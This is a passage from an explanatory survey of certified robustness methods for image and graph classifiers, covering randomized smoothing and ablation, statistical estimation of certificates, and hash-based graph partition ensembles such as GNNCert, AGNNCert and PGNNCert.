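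For the same digits, Lee and colleagues also tried every possible change of one or two pixels. The smoothed model stayed correct under every one-pixel change on 95.4% of the images, and the certificate covered 92.1%. For two pixels, the figures were 92.6% and 77.4%. The certificate covers fewer images because it must hold for every possible base classifier. For a restricted kind of decision tree, in which each entry appears at most once, they could calculate the exact worst case instead, which raised the guaranteed label probabilities by an average of 0.36 for one changed entry and 0.40 for two.

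### Hiding most of the input

*Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* (Levine and Feizi, 2019) hides parts of the input instead of adding noise. Each copy keeps only k of the input's d units, chosen at random. An attacker who changes r units affects only the copies that keep at least one of them.

The chance of that is a matter of counting. There are C(d, k) ways to choose k units out of d, and C(d − r, k) of them avoid all r altered units. The probability that a random copy contains an altered unit is therefore

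Δ = 1 − C(d − r, k) / C(d, k).

When a copy avoids the altered units, it is identical for the original and the attacked input, so the base classifier gives it the same label. No label's probability can then change by more than Δ. In the worst case every affected copy used to vote for the winner and now votes for the runner-up. The winner is left with at least pA − Δ and the runner-up with at most pB + Δ, and the label is safe if

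pA − pB > 2Δ.

The factor of two arises for the same reason as in a partition ensemble. An MNIST image has 784 pixels. If each copy keeps 45 of them, an attack on nine pixels reaches 41.4% of the copies, and an attack on ten reaches 44.8%. With pA = 0.90 and pB = 0.05, the difference of 0.85 is above 2 × 0.414 but below 2 × 0.448, so the radius is nine pixels. With the simpler test pA − Δ > 0.5, which leaves out the runner-up, the radius is only eight pixels.

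Even a unanimous vote cannot certify 12 pixels here, because Δ would exceed one half. The limit of 11 is still higher than for a partition ensemble with parts of about the same size. Dividing 784 pixels into 17 parts of about 46 gives a limit of eight, since in the worst case each altered pixel lies in a different part. The limit is higher for random subsets because they overlap and some contain several altered pixels, which together can change only that subset's one vote.

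Keeping fewer units, like using more parts, raises the limit on the radius but makes the copies harder to classify. Levine and Feizi measured the effect on MNIST, where the median radius again counts misclassified images as failures:

| Pixels kept | Clean accuracy | Median certified radius (pixels) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32.3% | none |
| 20 | 90.3% | 3 |
| 45 | 96.7% | 8 |
| 70 | 98.2% | 6 |
| 100 | 98.8% | 4 |

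The best median guarantee was seven pixels on CIFAR-10, where clean accuracy was 78%, compared with 93% for an ordinary network. On ImageNet it was 16 pixels, with each copy keeping 1,000 of 50,176 pixels. An attack on the MNIST classifier that kept 45 pixels per copy had to change a median of 31 pixels to succeed, so the classifier's true median robustness is between 8 and 31 pixels.

With Lee and colleagues' replacement noise, the comparable medians were four pixels on MNIST and a single colour channel of one pixel on ImageNet. A random replacement value can look like a real one, so the base classifier cannot reliably distinguish replaced pixels from original ones. Ablation marks the hidden pixels as missing. Levine and Feizi encode a brightness s as the pair (s, 1 − s) and a hidden pixel as (0, 0), which no real brightness can produce. They calculate that, for an ImageNet-sized input with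 random pixel values and the same required pA, an ablated copy carries more than twice as much information about the original as a copy with replacement noise.

The formula for Δ assumes that the number of units stays fixed, so it does not directly cover attacks that add or delete units. *PointGuard* (Liu, Jia and Gong, 2021) adapts the argument to point clouds, where such attacks are common. *Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) extends the argument to a weaker guarantee, that a label stays among the k most probable ones. The resulting radius is nearly, but not exactly, the largest possible, because there are finitely many possible ablated copies and there may be no set of them with exactly the probability that the worst case requires.

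### Estimating the probabilities

Nobody can compute pA exactly for a large neural network. In the MNIST example there are more than 10⁷³ ways to keep 45 pixels, and Gaussian noise has infinitely many outcomes. The certificate therefore relies on a random sample. Cohen and colleagues use the following procedure:

1. Classify a small number of noisy copies, such as 100, and take the most common label as the candidate.
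2. Classify a much larger number n of fresh copies, typically 100,000, and count the votes for the candidate.
3. From this count, compute a lower bound on pA that is too high with a probability of at most α, usually 0.001.
4. If the bound is 0.5 or less, abstain. Otherwise return the candidate and the radius, with the lower bound in place of pA and one minus the lower bound in place of pB.

The second sample has to be fresh because the candidate won the first one, perhaps partly by luck. Reusing those votes would make the candidate's probability look too high.

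Step 3 usually uses the Clopper–Pearson lower bound, which is the smallest value of pA that could plausibly have produced the count. If the candidate received v of n votes, the bound is the value of pA above which the chance of v or more votes exceeds α. Suppose 99% of the copies vote for the candidate and σ is 0.25. With 100 copies, the lower bound is about 0.911 and the certified radius is 0.34. With 100,000 copies, the bound rises to about 0.989 and the radius to 0.57, close to the 0.58 that the true probabilities would give.

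Setting pB to one minus pA assumes that all the remaining votes go to a single rival. This reduces the certified radius only slightly when pA is near 1, but by a lot when the votes are spread out. If pA is 0.6 and no rival has more than 0.1, the full formula gives a radius of 0.19 for σ = 0.25 and the simplified one gives 0.06. Bounding every label separately avoids this reduction, but all the bounds must then hold at once, so each gets a smaller share of the permitted error α and becomes looser. This matters most when there are many labels. The count also has to include every noisy copy. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) shows that computing vote shares from only the copies that pass a filter can produce false radii.

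The theorem concerns the label with the highest true probability, but a deployed classifier has to estimate that label from a sample each time. An attack just inside the certified radius may lower that label's probability to barely more than one half. The smoothed classifier's label has not changed, but a small sample can no longer identify it reliably, so the system may abstain. On unattacked ImageNet images with σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues' prediction procedure abstained on 12% of images when it used 100 noisy copies of each, and on 1% when it used 10,000.

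### The ceiling set by the sample size

The number of copies also limits the radius that can be certified. If the true probability is p, all n copies vote for the candidate with probability pⁿ. The highest lower bound on p that the procedure can return is therefore α^(1/n), the value at which a unanimous vote has probability α. For n = 100,000 and α = 0.001, this bound is 0.99993, which corresponds to a radius of 3.81σ. The procedure certifies only this radius even when the base classifier never changes its answer and the true radius is infinite. Certifying a radius of 4σ would take about 218,000 copies, and 5σ about 24 million.

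This ceiling explains the abrupt zeros in the results from *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022). They ran certification on 500 CIFAR-10 test images, with 100,000 noisy copies of each, at four noise levels. The entries show certified accuracy at each L2 distance.

| σ | Ceiling | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.46 | 87.8% | 77.8% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
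| 0.25 | 0.95 | 83.6% | 74.6% | 60.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 1.91 | 70.8% | 61.8% | 50.2% | 33.8% | 17.4% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 3.81 | 51.2% | 44.8% | 38.0% | 27.8% | 18.2% | 11.2% |

With σ = 0.25, the certified accuracy of zero at distance 1.0 does not measure how many images are robust at that distance. Certifying larger distances requires more noise, and at σ = 1.0 the classifier is right on only about half of the images even without an attack.

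The ceiling matters less for ablation, whose radius depends on Δ and stays bounded as pA approaches 1. Levine and Feizi normally used 10,000 copies and an error probability of 5%. When they repeated the MNIST and ImageNet tests with 100,000 copies and an error probability of 0.1%, the median radii did not change.

Certification is slow because it uses so many copies. According to *RRISE* (2026), certifying 50,000 ImageNet images with 100,000 copies each takes more than 1,500 hours on a graphics processor. If the only question is whether an input is robust at one chosen distance, a clear case may need just a few copies. But repeatedly checking an ordinary Clopper–Pearson bound until it gives the desired answer would invalidate the guarantee, since every check adds another chance of error. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (Voráček,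 2024) instead uses confidence sequences, which are bounds that hold at every sample size simultaneously with a total error probability of at most α, so sampling can stop as soon as the answer is clear. On CIFAR-10, deciding whether an image was robust took an average of 531 copies at distance 0.5 and about 2,100 at distance 2.

Voráček also improves the bound for a fixed sample. Vote counts are whole numbers, so the Clopper–Pearson bound is usually slightly more conservative than α requires. Adding a random draw to the calculation removes the excess conservatism and relaxes the ceiling, while keeping the error probability at exactly α.

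The proof also assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round. When a program adds noise to a number, the last digits of the result can reveal the original number, so noisy copies of different inputs that overlap in theory may be distinguishable in practice. Voráček and Hein built a base classifier that detects these traces. The standard procedure certified a radius of 1.26 around the input 0.82, although the smoothed classifier gives a different label at 0, only 0.82 away. They applied the same method to 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, sorted into two classes, and obtained 100% certified accuracy at distance 3, although an attacker could fool the classifier on every image with a change of size at most 1. A dishonest vendor could use such a classifier to pass a safety test. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) found that rounding errors also break certificates for linear models and certificates produced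 by a network verifier. It proposes interval arithmetic, which tracks the possible error. For smoothing, Voráček and Hein round the noisy inputs to a fixed grid and draw the grid values directly from random integers. They compute the probabilities precisely enough that the remaining error is negligible. This reduced the false radius of 1.26 to a correct 0.6. For the ordinary image classifiers they tested, certified accuracy hardly changed, and certifying a CIFAR-10 image took 9.87 seconds instead of 9.82 when they reused the same noise for all images. Discrete noise avoids the addition, but its likelihoods can be too small for ordinary floating-point numbers, so Lee and colleagues calculate them with large whole numbers.

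## How are graphs divided so that one edit changes few votes?

A graph is harder to divide than a point cloud because every edge connects two nodes and a node's features spread to its neighbours. GNNCert, which Xia and colleagues designed for labelling whole graphs, can divide the edges, the node features, or both. It assigns them to groups using only the nodes' identification numbers.

Take six accounts that form two triangles joined by one link:

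```
1       5
| \   / |
|  3-4  |
| /   \ |
2       6
```

GNNCert uses MD5 as its hash function, but this example uses a simpler one. We write each edge's two account numbers side by side, with the smaller first, and divide by 3. The remainder determines which of the three parts the edge goes into. Edge 1–2 becomes 12, which leaves a remainder of 0.

| Part | Remainder | Edges |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1–2, 4–5 |
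| B | 1 | 1–3, 3–4, 4–6 |
| C | 2 | 2–3, 5–6 |

Each part keeps all six accounts and their features. Adding or deleting an edge changes only one part, so the margin theorem applies with an impact factor of 1. If all three votes agree, the radius is one edge.

Feature division instead keeps all seven edges in every part, but each part has only some accounts' features, with zeros replacing the rest. Grouping accounts by the remainder when their number is divided by 5 gives five groups, with accounts 1 and 6 together and each other account alone. Rewriting one account's features alters only one part and so changes at most one vote. A unanimous vote of five is therefore certified against changes to any two accounts' features.

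To protect against both kinds of change, GNNCert pairs every edge group with every feature group, which makes 15 parts here. Each edge now appears in five parts, one for each feature group, so one edge edit alters five parts. Changing one account's features alters three, one for each edge group. In general, with Ts edge groups and Tf feature groups, a vote that can withstand M altered parts has a radius of

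⌊M / Tf⌋ edges, or ⌊M / Ts⌋ nodes with changed features.

A unanimous vote of 15 withstands seven altered parts, so it tolerates changes to one edge or two accounts, the same as before. It also tolerates changes to one edge and one account together, because the five parts affected by the edge and the three affected by the account have one in common, making seven in total. But the votes are less likely to be unanimous, since each part now lacks most of the edges and most of the features. If the vote is 12 to 3, M falls to 4, which is enough for one account but not for an edge.

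Xia and colleagues use 30 groups of each kind by default, which makes 900 parts. An average graph in PROTEINS, a standard set of protein structures, has 39 nodes and 73 edges, so each part would have two or three edges and the features of one or two nodes. Li and Wang found that the combined division certified at most 7 changes on this dataset, compared with 15 for their own method. Dividing only the edges is much less harmful. With 30 parts, Xia and colleagues lost at most 3 percentage points of clean accuracy on six of eight datasets, and up to 15 on the other two.

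### One new node can reach every part

Suppose the attacker opens account 7 and links it to accounts 1, 2 and 3. The new edges are numbered 17, 27 and 37, with remainders 2, 0 and 1, so one lands in each part and the new account can change every vote. With 30 parts, a new account with 16 links could overturn even a unanimous result.

The features of account 7 would affect all three votes even if the account had no links, because edge division puts every node in every part and a network that labels a whole graph usually averages over all its nodes.

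One remedy is to assign nodes to parts by hash, so that each node appears in only one part. Xia and colleagues tried this on MUTAG, a set of 188 molecules. Certified accuracy was 59% against one added or deleted node with any number of edges. Under edge division, it was 92% against one added or deleted edge.

This cannot work when the task is to label a single node, because the node would appear in only one part and receive one vote. Li and Wang also consider keeping all nodes in every part, but only the edges that touch that part's own group of nodes. The target then gets a vote from every part. However, messages travel along an edge in both directions, so a manipulated node outside the group can still send its features to its neighbours inside it. The node could therefore alter every part whose group includes one of its neighbours.

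### Counting edges or counting nodes

AGNNCert, Li and Wang's method, has two versions. The edge-centric version divides edges in the same way as GNNCert, but extends the proof to manipulated nodes. A node has no edges in most parts, and an isolated node sends no messages. Whatever the attacker does to its features, the other nodes in that part compute the same representations as before. A manipulated node can therefore affect other nodes only in the parts that contain at least one of its edges, and the number of altered votes is at most

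edges added or deleted + edges of injected or deleted nodes + edges of nodes with changed features.

Changing the features of a well-connected node uses up a lot of the certified radius. In Amazon-C, a network of products that customers buy together, a product has 71.5 links on average, so changing the features of one such product uses up about 72 units of the radius.

The node-centric version replaces each edge u–v with two directed edges, u→v and v→u, which each carry messages in one direction. The hash of the sender's number decides the part, so all of a node's outgoing edges go to the same one. Every part still contains all the nodes. With three parts, the six accounts are divided like this:

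| Part | Senders | Directed edges |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 6 | 3→1, 3→2, 3→4, 6→4, 6→5 |
| B | 1, 4 | 1→2, 1→3, 4→3, 4→5, 4→6 |
| C | 2, 5 | 2→1, 2→3, 5→4, 5→6 |

Now the attacker opens account 7 again and links it to accounts 1, 2 and 3. Dividing 7 by 3 leaves a remainder of 1, so all three outgoing edges go to part B. The edges in the opposite direction, 3→7, 1→7 and 2→7, go to parts A, B and C respectively. Account 7 therefore has edges in every part, but in A and C it only receives messages.

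When the network labels account 2, the first round of message passing in part A combines account 2's features with those of account 3, exactly as it did before the attack. Account 3 doesn't receive anything from account 7 in part A either, so the second round and any later rounds are also unchanged. Account 7 sends nothing in part C. Only the vote from part B can change, and this would still be true if account 7 had a thousand links.

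Adding an ordinary edge is more complicated because it can alter two parts. A new link between accounts 1 and 6 adds 1→6 to part B and 6→1 to part A. In part B, account 6 receives a new message but sends none, so only its own label can change. In part A, only account 1's label can change. Accounts 1 and 6 therefore have at most one altered vote each, and the other accounts have none.

| Change | Altered votes, edge-centric | Altered votes, node-centric |
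|---|---|---|
| Add or delete an edge | at most 1 | at most 1 |
| Inject or delete a node with d edges | at most d | at most 1 |
| Change the features of a node with d edges | at most d | at most 1 |

When the classifier labels a whole graph, the nodes that receive messages also affect the result, because the final average includes every node. Li and Wang therefore remove all nodes outside a part's own group, then add one blank node that receives an edge from each remaining node. This keeps the guarantee but discards every edge between different groups. Among the six accounts, no edge joins two members of the same group, so all seven edges are lost. With T groups of equal size, only about one edge in T remains, so the classifier must label the graph almost entirely from its nodes.

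### What the guarantee assumes

Edge-centric division protects against edge edits with any base classifier, because the parts without an edited edge stay the same. The bounds for manipulated nodes also require that information travel only along edges. A graph transformer that lets every node attend to every other node does not meet this requirement, and neither does a network that rescales features using an average over the whole graph.

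Node-centric division also requires the network to count only incoming edges when it scales messages. Some networks scale a message by the number of edges its sender has. In such a network, the new edge 2→7 in part C would weaken the messages from account 2 to accounts 1 and 3, even though account 7 sends nothing.

The target's own features are a more serious exception. When account 2 is being labelled, its features appear in every part, so rewriting them could change every vote. Li and Wang state their theorem for any target node, but their proof covers only the influence of manipulated nodes on other nodes. The certificate protects account 2 if a fraudster changes its links, opens accounts around it or edits its neighbours' profiles, but not if the fraudster edits account 2's own profile, which is one of the attacks Li and Wang use to motivate their method.

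The edge-centric proof also has a gap for whole graphs, because an isolated node sends no messages but its features still enter the final average. A follow-up on poisoning, *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2025), closes this gap by deleting isolated nodes from every part. AGNNCert needs the same step for its edge-centric guarantee to cover injected nodes and changed features in whole graphs.

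### How large are the certified changes?

Li and Wang tested AGNNCert on labelling single nodes in four networks of papers or products, and on labelling whole graphs in four sets of molecules and proteins. They trained the base classifier, a graph convolutional network (GCN), on both the original graphs and their parts. A GCN is a common type of graph neural network that averages over neighbours. The edge-centric and node-centric versions both reached about 70% certified node accuracy at size 200 and about 60% certified graph accuracy at size 10, where size is the number of edges for the edge-centric version and of edges and nodes together for the node-centric one. Clean accuracy was usually within 5 percentage points of an ordinary network's.

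The paper's defaults are 30 parts for nodes and 300 for whole graphs. Thirty parts can certify at most 15 changes, so the result for 200 changes must come from a run with at least 400 parts.

With so many parts, a certified size of 200 is less impressive than it sounds. Papers in the Cora-ML citation network have 5.6 links on average. With 400 parts, a paper with six links has a neighbour in at most six of them. In the other 394, the same classifier receives the same features and no neighbours, so it gives the same answer. The vote is at least 394 to 6, which certifies at least 193 edges however well the classifier uses the links. The certified accuracy of 70% at size 200 therefore depends mainly on how well the classifier can label a paper from its own features.

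Li and Wang also tried two larger datasets. In Amazon2M, the task is to sort products into 47 categories. In Big-Vul, the task is to detect security flaws in C and C++ functions. Each function is represented as a graph, with statements as nodes and the flow of control or data as edges.

| | Amazon2M | Big-Vul |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 2.4 million nodes, 61.9 million edges | 18,103 graphs, each with 117 edges on average |
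| Clean accuracy, ordinary network | 72% | 70% |
| Clean accuracy, AGNNCert | 68% | 69% |
| Parts in the timed run | 80 | 30 |
| Test time, ordinary network | 1.1 seconds | 2.3 seconds |
| Test time, AGNNCert | 107 seconds | 65 seconds |
| Certified size reported | up to 50 edges and nodes (node-centric) | up to 24 edges (edge-centric) |

Certifying 50 changes takes at least 100 parts, and certifying 24 takes at least 48, so these sizes come from runs with more parts than the timed runs. Computation grows in proportion to the number of parts because the network has to classify each one.

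Big-Vul is also a weak test of accuracy. It contains 10,900 vulnerable functions and 7,203 harmless ones, so labeling every function vulnerable would be right about 60% of the time. AGNNCert's clean accuracy is only 9 percentage points higher.

### Dividing the training graphs

AGNNCert uses one trained classifier for every part, so an attacker who poisons its training data may change all the votes. PGNNCert, from the follow-up by Li and colleagues, trains a separate classifier for each part. It divides every training graph into S subgraphs with the same hash rule, then collects the first subgraph of every graph into one training set, the second into another, and so on. At test time it divides the new graph in the same way, and each classifier votes on the subgraph with the same number as those it was trained on.

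An edge edit in a training graph changes one subgraph, and therefore one training set and one classifier. Training must be repeatable, as in Deep Partition Aggregation. Deep Partition Aggregation would give each classifier a few complete graphs, whereas PGNNCert gives every classifier a small piece of every graph. An attacker who completely rewrites one training graph could therefore affect every vote in PGNNCert. Flipping one graph's label would do the same, because all its subgraphs inherit that label, so PGNNCert has no certificate for label flips.

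Node-centric division also becomes weaker when the task is to label nodes. A new edge between accounts 1 and 6 changes parts A and B. At test time, it can change only one of the two votes on any account, but during training each part's classifier learns from all the labelled accounts. The edge may therefore change both classifiers, so PGNNCert counts each edge edit twice. Injected and deleted nodes still count once each if they aren't among the labelled training nodes.

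Changes to node features are harder to certify against. Each part contains all the nodes, so if an attacker edits the features of a labelled training node, the change appears in every training set. Gosch and colleagues conclude that PGNNCert's feature certificate applies only to whole graphs.

By default, Li and colleagues used 50 parts for nodes and 60 for whole graphs. They report certified sizes of up to 25 and 30, the most a unanimous vote allows. Certified accuracy can drop well before these limits. The table compares PGNNCert with bagging, which trains each classifier on a random sample of complete graphs. DD is another set of protein structures.

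| Dataset | Method | No attack | 5 edges | 10 edges | 15 edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROTEINS | Bagging | 75.6% | 20.5% | 0% | 0% |
| | PGNNCert, edge-centric | 74.4% | 51.8% | 26.0% | 0% |
| | PGNNCert, node-centric | 77.8% | 47.4% | 10.2% | 0% |
| DD | Bagging | 78.5% | 31.1% | 0% | 0% |
| | PGNNCert, edge-centric | 79.2% | 57.8% | 33.0% | 6.3% |
| | PGNNCert, node-centric | 77.1% | 34.4% | 0.6% | 0% |

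PGNNCert does better here partly because the attack is measured in edges. Ten edge edits can touch ten different training graphs, and bagging counts each one as completely rewritten. If the attacker could replace a few whole graphs, bagging would give the more useful guarantee.

Li and colleagues also ran the poisoning attack Metattack against the node-centric version on Cora-ML, with 60 parts. Certified accuracy at size 25 was 58.8%. When the attack changed 40 edges and nodes, well beyond that size, accuracy fell only from 67.5% to 66.1%. The drop may be small more because the attack is weak than because the defence is strong. Gosch and colleagues also had little success transferring attacks from a single network to their own graph ensemble, and they describe designing attacks for such ensembles as an open problem.

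### Filling in the missing edges

In 2026, Gosch and colleagues presented a successor called ST-GPA, which addresses the lack of edges in each part. On Cora-ML, they found that the parts had almost no connections once there were more than 50 of them, and that PGNNCert's certified accuracy was below the accuracy of a model that ignores edges. ST-GPA therefore adds artificial edges to each part before training the classifier that votes:

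1. Train a graph neural network on the part's few real edges, and let it predict a label for every node.
2. Connect pairs of nodes that it assigns to the same class, starting with the pairs it is most confident about.
3. Train a second network on the enlarged graph and use its answer as the part's vote.

The guarantee still holds because ST-GPA computes a part's artificial edges only from that part's real edges and from data the attacker cannot change. One edited edge may change thousands of artificial edges, but only in the same part. In most experiments, Gosch and colleagues added up to 20 times as many edges as the original graph contained. With 800 parts, this typically restored clean accuracy to between 70% and 80%.

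When 80 parts share the 843 training labels of Cora-ML, each part has about ten labels for seven classes, and the ensemble's clean accuracy is close to 40%, compared with 79% for an undivided network. To make up for the shortage, ST-GPA first spreads the labels along the graph's edges, then trains a network on the enlarged set and adds the network's most confident predictions as further labels. This raises clean accuracy to around 80%.

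If an attacker can change both edges and labels, ST-GPA must divide both. On the smaller datasets, this limited the method to about ten parts, which gave hardly any protection against even one change. PubMed, with 19,717 papers, was large enough for 250 parts.

The artificial edges only help if connected nodes usually belong to the same class. On synthetic graphs, they began to help when about 60% of edges joined nodes of the same class, and the benefit was strong above 70%. In Cora, a citation network, 81% of edges join nodes of the same class. A payment network in which criminals deal mostly with honest customers could have a far lower percentage. Adding edges to every part is also slow, and Gosch and colleagues could not scale it to a citation network of 169,343 papers.

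### Who assigns the identification numbers?

GNNCert, AGNNCert and PGNNCert all hash node IDs. Their proofs assume that every node present both before and after an attack keeps the same ID.

The guarantee still holds if the attacker chooses the ID numbers of new nodes, provided no two nodes share a number. In node-centric division, the number determines which part a new node alters, but the node still alters only one vote. In edge-centric division, the attacker can choose a number that sends each of the node's edges to a different part, but the proof already allows for this worst case.

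Renumbering existing nodes is much more damaging, for the same reason that a point's part must not depend on its position in a file. If an account's number is its position in a list, inserting an account at the top turns accounts 1 to 6 into 2 to 7. Edge 1–2 becomes 2–3 and moves from part A to part C. The other six edges also change parts, so every vote may change. Deleting an account has the same effect if the later ones move up.

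The certificate could cover a limited amount of renumbering. If one account other than the target gets a new number, its outgoing edges move together from one part to another in node-centric division, which changes at most two votes at test time. In edge-centric division, each of its edges may move separately, so renumbering the account could change two votes per edge.

Banks and social networks can meet the assumption by giving every account a permanent number. Molecules and computer programs have no such numbers, so their nodes are often numbered by their order in a file. In Big-Vul, the attacker may be the code's author. If the numbers follow the order of the statements, adding one harmless line at the start of a function renumbers everything after it, and the certificate for 24 edges no longer applies. Li and Wang acknowledge that an attacker can change many node numbers without changing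 what a program does, but they discuss this only as an obstacle to comparing two programs.

Xia and colleagues tested another effect of numbering by writing the larger node number of each edge first instead of the smaller. This places the edges in different parts, but certified accuracy on MUTAG stayed at 92% for one edge. Average accuracy therefore doesn't seem to depend much on which parts the edges are placed in. But they used one order throughout each test, so they didn't test what happens when an attacker renumbers the nodes of a graph that already has a certificate.

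Gosch and colleagues avoid identification numbers. ST-GPA hashes the features of an edge's two nodes in both orders and adds the results, so node numbering has no effect. The features must then be trustworthy, because an attacker who edits one node's features could move all of that node's edges to other parts. For a fraud detector, account numbers are the safer choice, since the platform issues them and the account holder writes the profile.

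## How is random noise fitted to graphs?

Randomized smoothing does not require dividing the graph into fixed parts or giving its nodes permanent numbers. The base classifier labels thousands of noisy copies of the whole graph, and an ordinary graph neural network gives the same output when the nodes are renumbered. But it is hard to find noise that hides an attacker's edges without destroying the graph.

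The simplest discrete noise flips every yes-or-no entry with the same probability. It fails on most graphs because nearly all pairs of nodes are unlinked. The citation graph Cora-ML has 2,810 papers and 7,981 links, but 3.9 million pairs of papers. Flipping each pair with 1% probability removes about 80 real links and adds about 39,000 false ones. Bojchevski and colleagues calculate that each paper then has around 28 random links, compared with about 6 real ones.

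Even this much noise gives almost no protection. The winning label needs more than 99.5% of the votes to withstand one changed edge, and about 99.995% to withstand two, according to the Neyman–Pearson calculation for flipped entries. A unanimous vote among 100,000 copies only establishes a share of at least 99.993%, so it can't certify the prediction against two changed edges.

### Separate rates for deletion and addition

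Bojchevski and colleagues' sparsity-aware smoothing deletes each existing edge with probability p₋ and adds each missing edge with probability p₊. In a sparse graph, p₋ can be large while p₊ stays very small or zero. The certificate has separate radii for edges the attacker adds and edges the attacker deletes. The same noise works for node features that are mostly zeros, such as a list of which words a paper contains.

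The calculation is easy when the noise only deletes edges. Suppose it deletes each edge with probability 0.9 and the attacker has added r edges. All r of them vanish from a noisy copy with probability q = 0.9^r. When that happens, the copy is indistinguishable from a noisy copy of the original graph, so the labels keep their old shares, pA and pB. In the worst case, every other copy votes for the runner-up. The new shares are then

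q·pA for the winner, and q·pB + (1 − q) for the runner-up.

With pA = 0.95 and pB = 0.05, six added edges give q = 0.531, and the winner is still ahead by 0.505 to 0.495. Seven give q = 0.478, and the winner could lose by 0.454 to 0.546. The certified radius is therefore six added edges. A unanimous vote would not increase it, because q would still have to exceed one half.

The same votes certify far more deletions. If the attacker deletes r edges, no noisy copy of the attacked graph contains them, and a noisy copy of the original lacks all of them with probability 0.9^r. For 21 deletions this probability is 0.109. In the worst case, the other 0.891 of the original's noisy copies all voted for the winner. Copies that lack all 21 edges and voted for the winner then still make up at least 0.95 − 0.891 = 0.059 of the total, while those that voted for the runner-up make up at most 0.05. With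 22 deletions, the runner-up could overtake the winner.

An attacker who does both faces a joint limit. For the same votes and noise, the largest certified combinations include these:

| Edges added, up to | Edges deleted, up to |
|---|---|
| 0 | 21 |
| 3 | 17 |
| 5 | 10 |
| 6 | 1 |

A money launderer who reroutes a transaction deletes one edge and adds another, so this vote covers five reroutings but not six.

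Noise that removes the attacker's edges also removes original ones. A paper with six links loses all of them in 53% of the copies, just as six added edges all disappear in 53%. Raising p₋ to 0.99 would increase the limit from 6 added edges to 68, but the six-link paper would then have no neighbours in 94% of the copies. As with AGNNCert at 400 parts, the guarantee would depend mainly on how well the classifier labels papers from their own features.

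Adding false edges as noise also helps resist an attacker who adds edges, because an unfamiliar edge in a noisy copy could then be noise. With p₋ = 0.6 and p₊ = 0, no vote can certify a label against more than one added edge. With p₊ = 0.2, an edge added by the attacker appears in 40% of the noisy copies of the attacked graph and 20% of the noisy copies of the original. These distributions overlap enough that a label with 98% of the votes is certified against 20 added edges. On Cora-ML, however, this noise would give each paper more than 560 false links.

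### Intercepting messages

Sparsity-aware smoothing works with any classifier, so its proof must cover classifiers in which a single altered node changes every vote. A graph neural network with K layers can't behave like that, because altered features reach a target node only along paths of at most K edges. *Randomized Message-Interception Smoothing* (Scholten, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2023) uses this limit to certify against an attacker who rewrites all the features of several nodes.

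Their noise deletes each edge with probability p_d and hides all the features of each node with probability p_a. A message from a manipulated node w gets through only if the noise leaves the node's features visible and at least one path to the target intact. The chance of this is at most

Δ(w) = (1 − p_a) × [ 1 − ∏ (1 − (1 − p_d)^L) ]

where the product runs over all paths from w to the target of at most K edges, and L is the number of edges on the path. The bound treats the paths as independent. For networks with one or two layers it is exact.

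Suppose p_a is 0.8 and p_d is 0.5, and the network has two layers.

| Manipulated node | Chance that its features reach the target |
|---|---|
| the target itself | 0.20 |
| a neighbour, by one edge only | 0.10 |
| a neighbour that also shares another neighbour with the target | 0.125 |
| a node two steps away, by one path | 0.05 |
| a node two steps away, by two paths | 0.0875 |

If the attacker controls several nodes, the chance that at least one message arrives is at most Δ = 1 − ∏ (1 − Δ(w)). The prediction doesn't change on copies without such a message, so the label is safe if pA − pB > 2Δ, as in randomized ablation. Nobody knows which nodes the attacker controls, so the certificate uses those with the largest Δ(w).

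If each neighbour has only one route to the target, an attacker does the most damage by choosing the target first and then its neighbours. The target and three neighbours give Δ = 1 − 0.8 × 0.9³ = 0.417. A vote of 0.95 to 0.05 withstands this because its margin, 0.90, is more than 2Δ = 0.834. A fourth neighbour would raise Δ to 0.475 and 2Δ to 0.95, which is more than the margin, so the radius is four nodes. Without edge deletion, every node within reach would have a Δ(w) of 0.2, and the same vote would give a radius of only two nodes.

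This guarantee covers changes to the target node's own features, which AGNNCert's proof does not. Deleting edges doesn't protect against these changes, because a node needs no edge to use its own features. The only protection is hiding the features, which the noise does with probability p_a for each node. If the noise hides features but never deletes edges, Scholten and colleagues show that certifying r nodes requires p_a to be larger than the r-th root of one half. With p_a = 0.8, at most three nodes can be certified, however clear the vote is.

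The guarantee for distant nodes depends on trustworthy edges. An attacker who adds edges would open new paths, and the certificate covers structural changes only if the altered graph is already known. Permanently deleting some edges before smoothing leaves fewer paths to intercept, and Scholten and colleagues found that this raised certified robustness while keeping accuracy high. The method also needs few random copies. Certifying Cora-ML took 17 seconds, compared with up to 25 minutes for the sparsity-aware method.

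### Removing whole nodes

Message interception doesn't cover injected nodes, such as new accounts, because they come with new edges. *Node-aware Bi-smoothing* (Lai, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) cites an attack that doubled a classifier's error rate by injecting one node with one edge. The paper's certificate covers a stated number of new nodes, each with arbitrary features and a limited number of edges.

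Edge deletion alone can be extended to node injection. A defender can add isolated nodes to the original graph in advance, which doesn't affect the other nodes in a message-passing network, and treat the injection as an attack that connects them. But the noise then has to delete every one of the attacker's edges. If the attacker injects ten nodes with five edges each and the noise deletes each edge with probability 0.9, the probability of deleting all 50 is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, while certification needs more than 50%.

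Node-aware bi-smoothing also removes nodes at random, and removing a node takes all its edges with it. If the noise removes each node with probability 0.9 and each edge with the same probability, an injected node with five edges loses its connections with a probability of at least

0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9⁵ = 0.959.

The probability that all ten lose them is at least 0.959¹⁰, or about 66%, and a vote of 0.80 to 0.20 is then enough for a certificate.

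When Lai and colleagues tested an attack of this size, the certified accuracy was 35%, compared with zero for the edge-deletion method and for a method based on random samples of nodes, which put no limit on how many edges a new node could have. A variant designed for poisoning reached 55% by leaving isolated nodes out of the prediction. Leaving votes out can break a guarantee unless they still count towards the total. This problem comes up again below with a later method from the same group.

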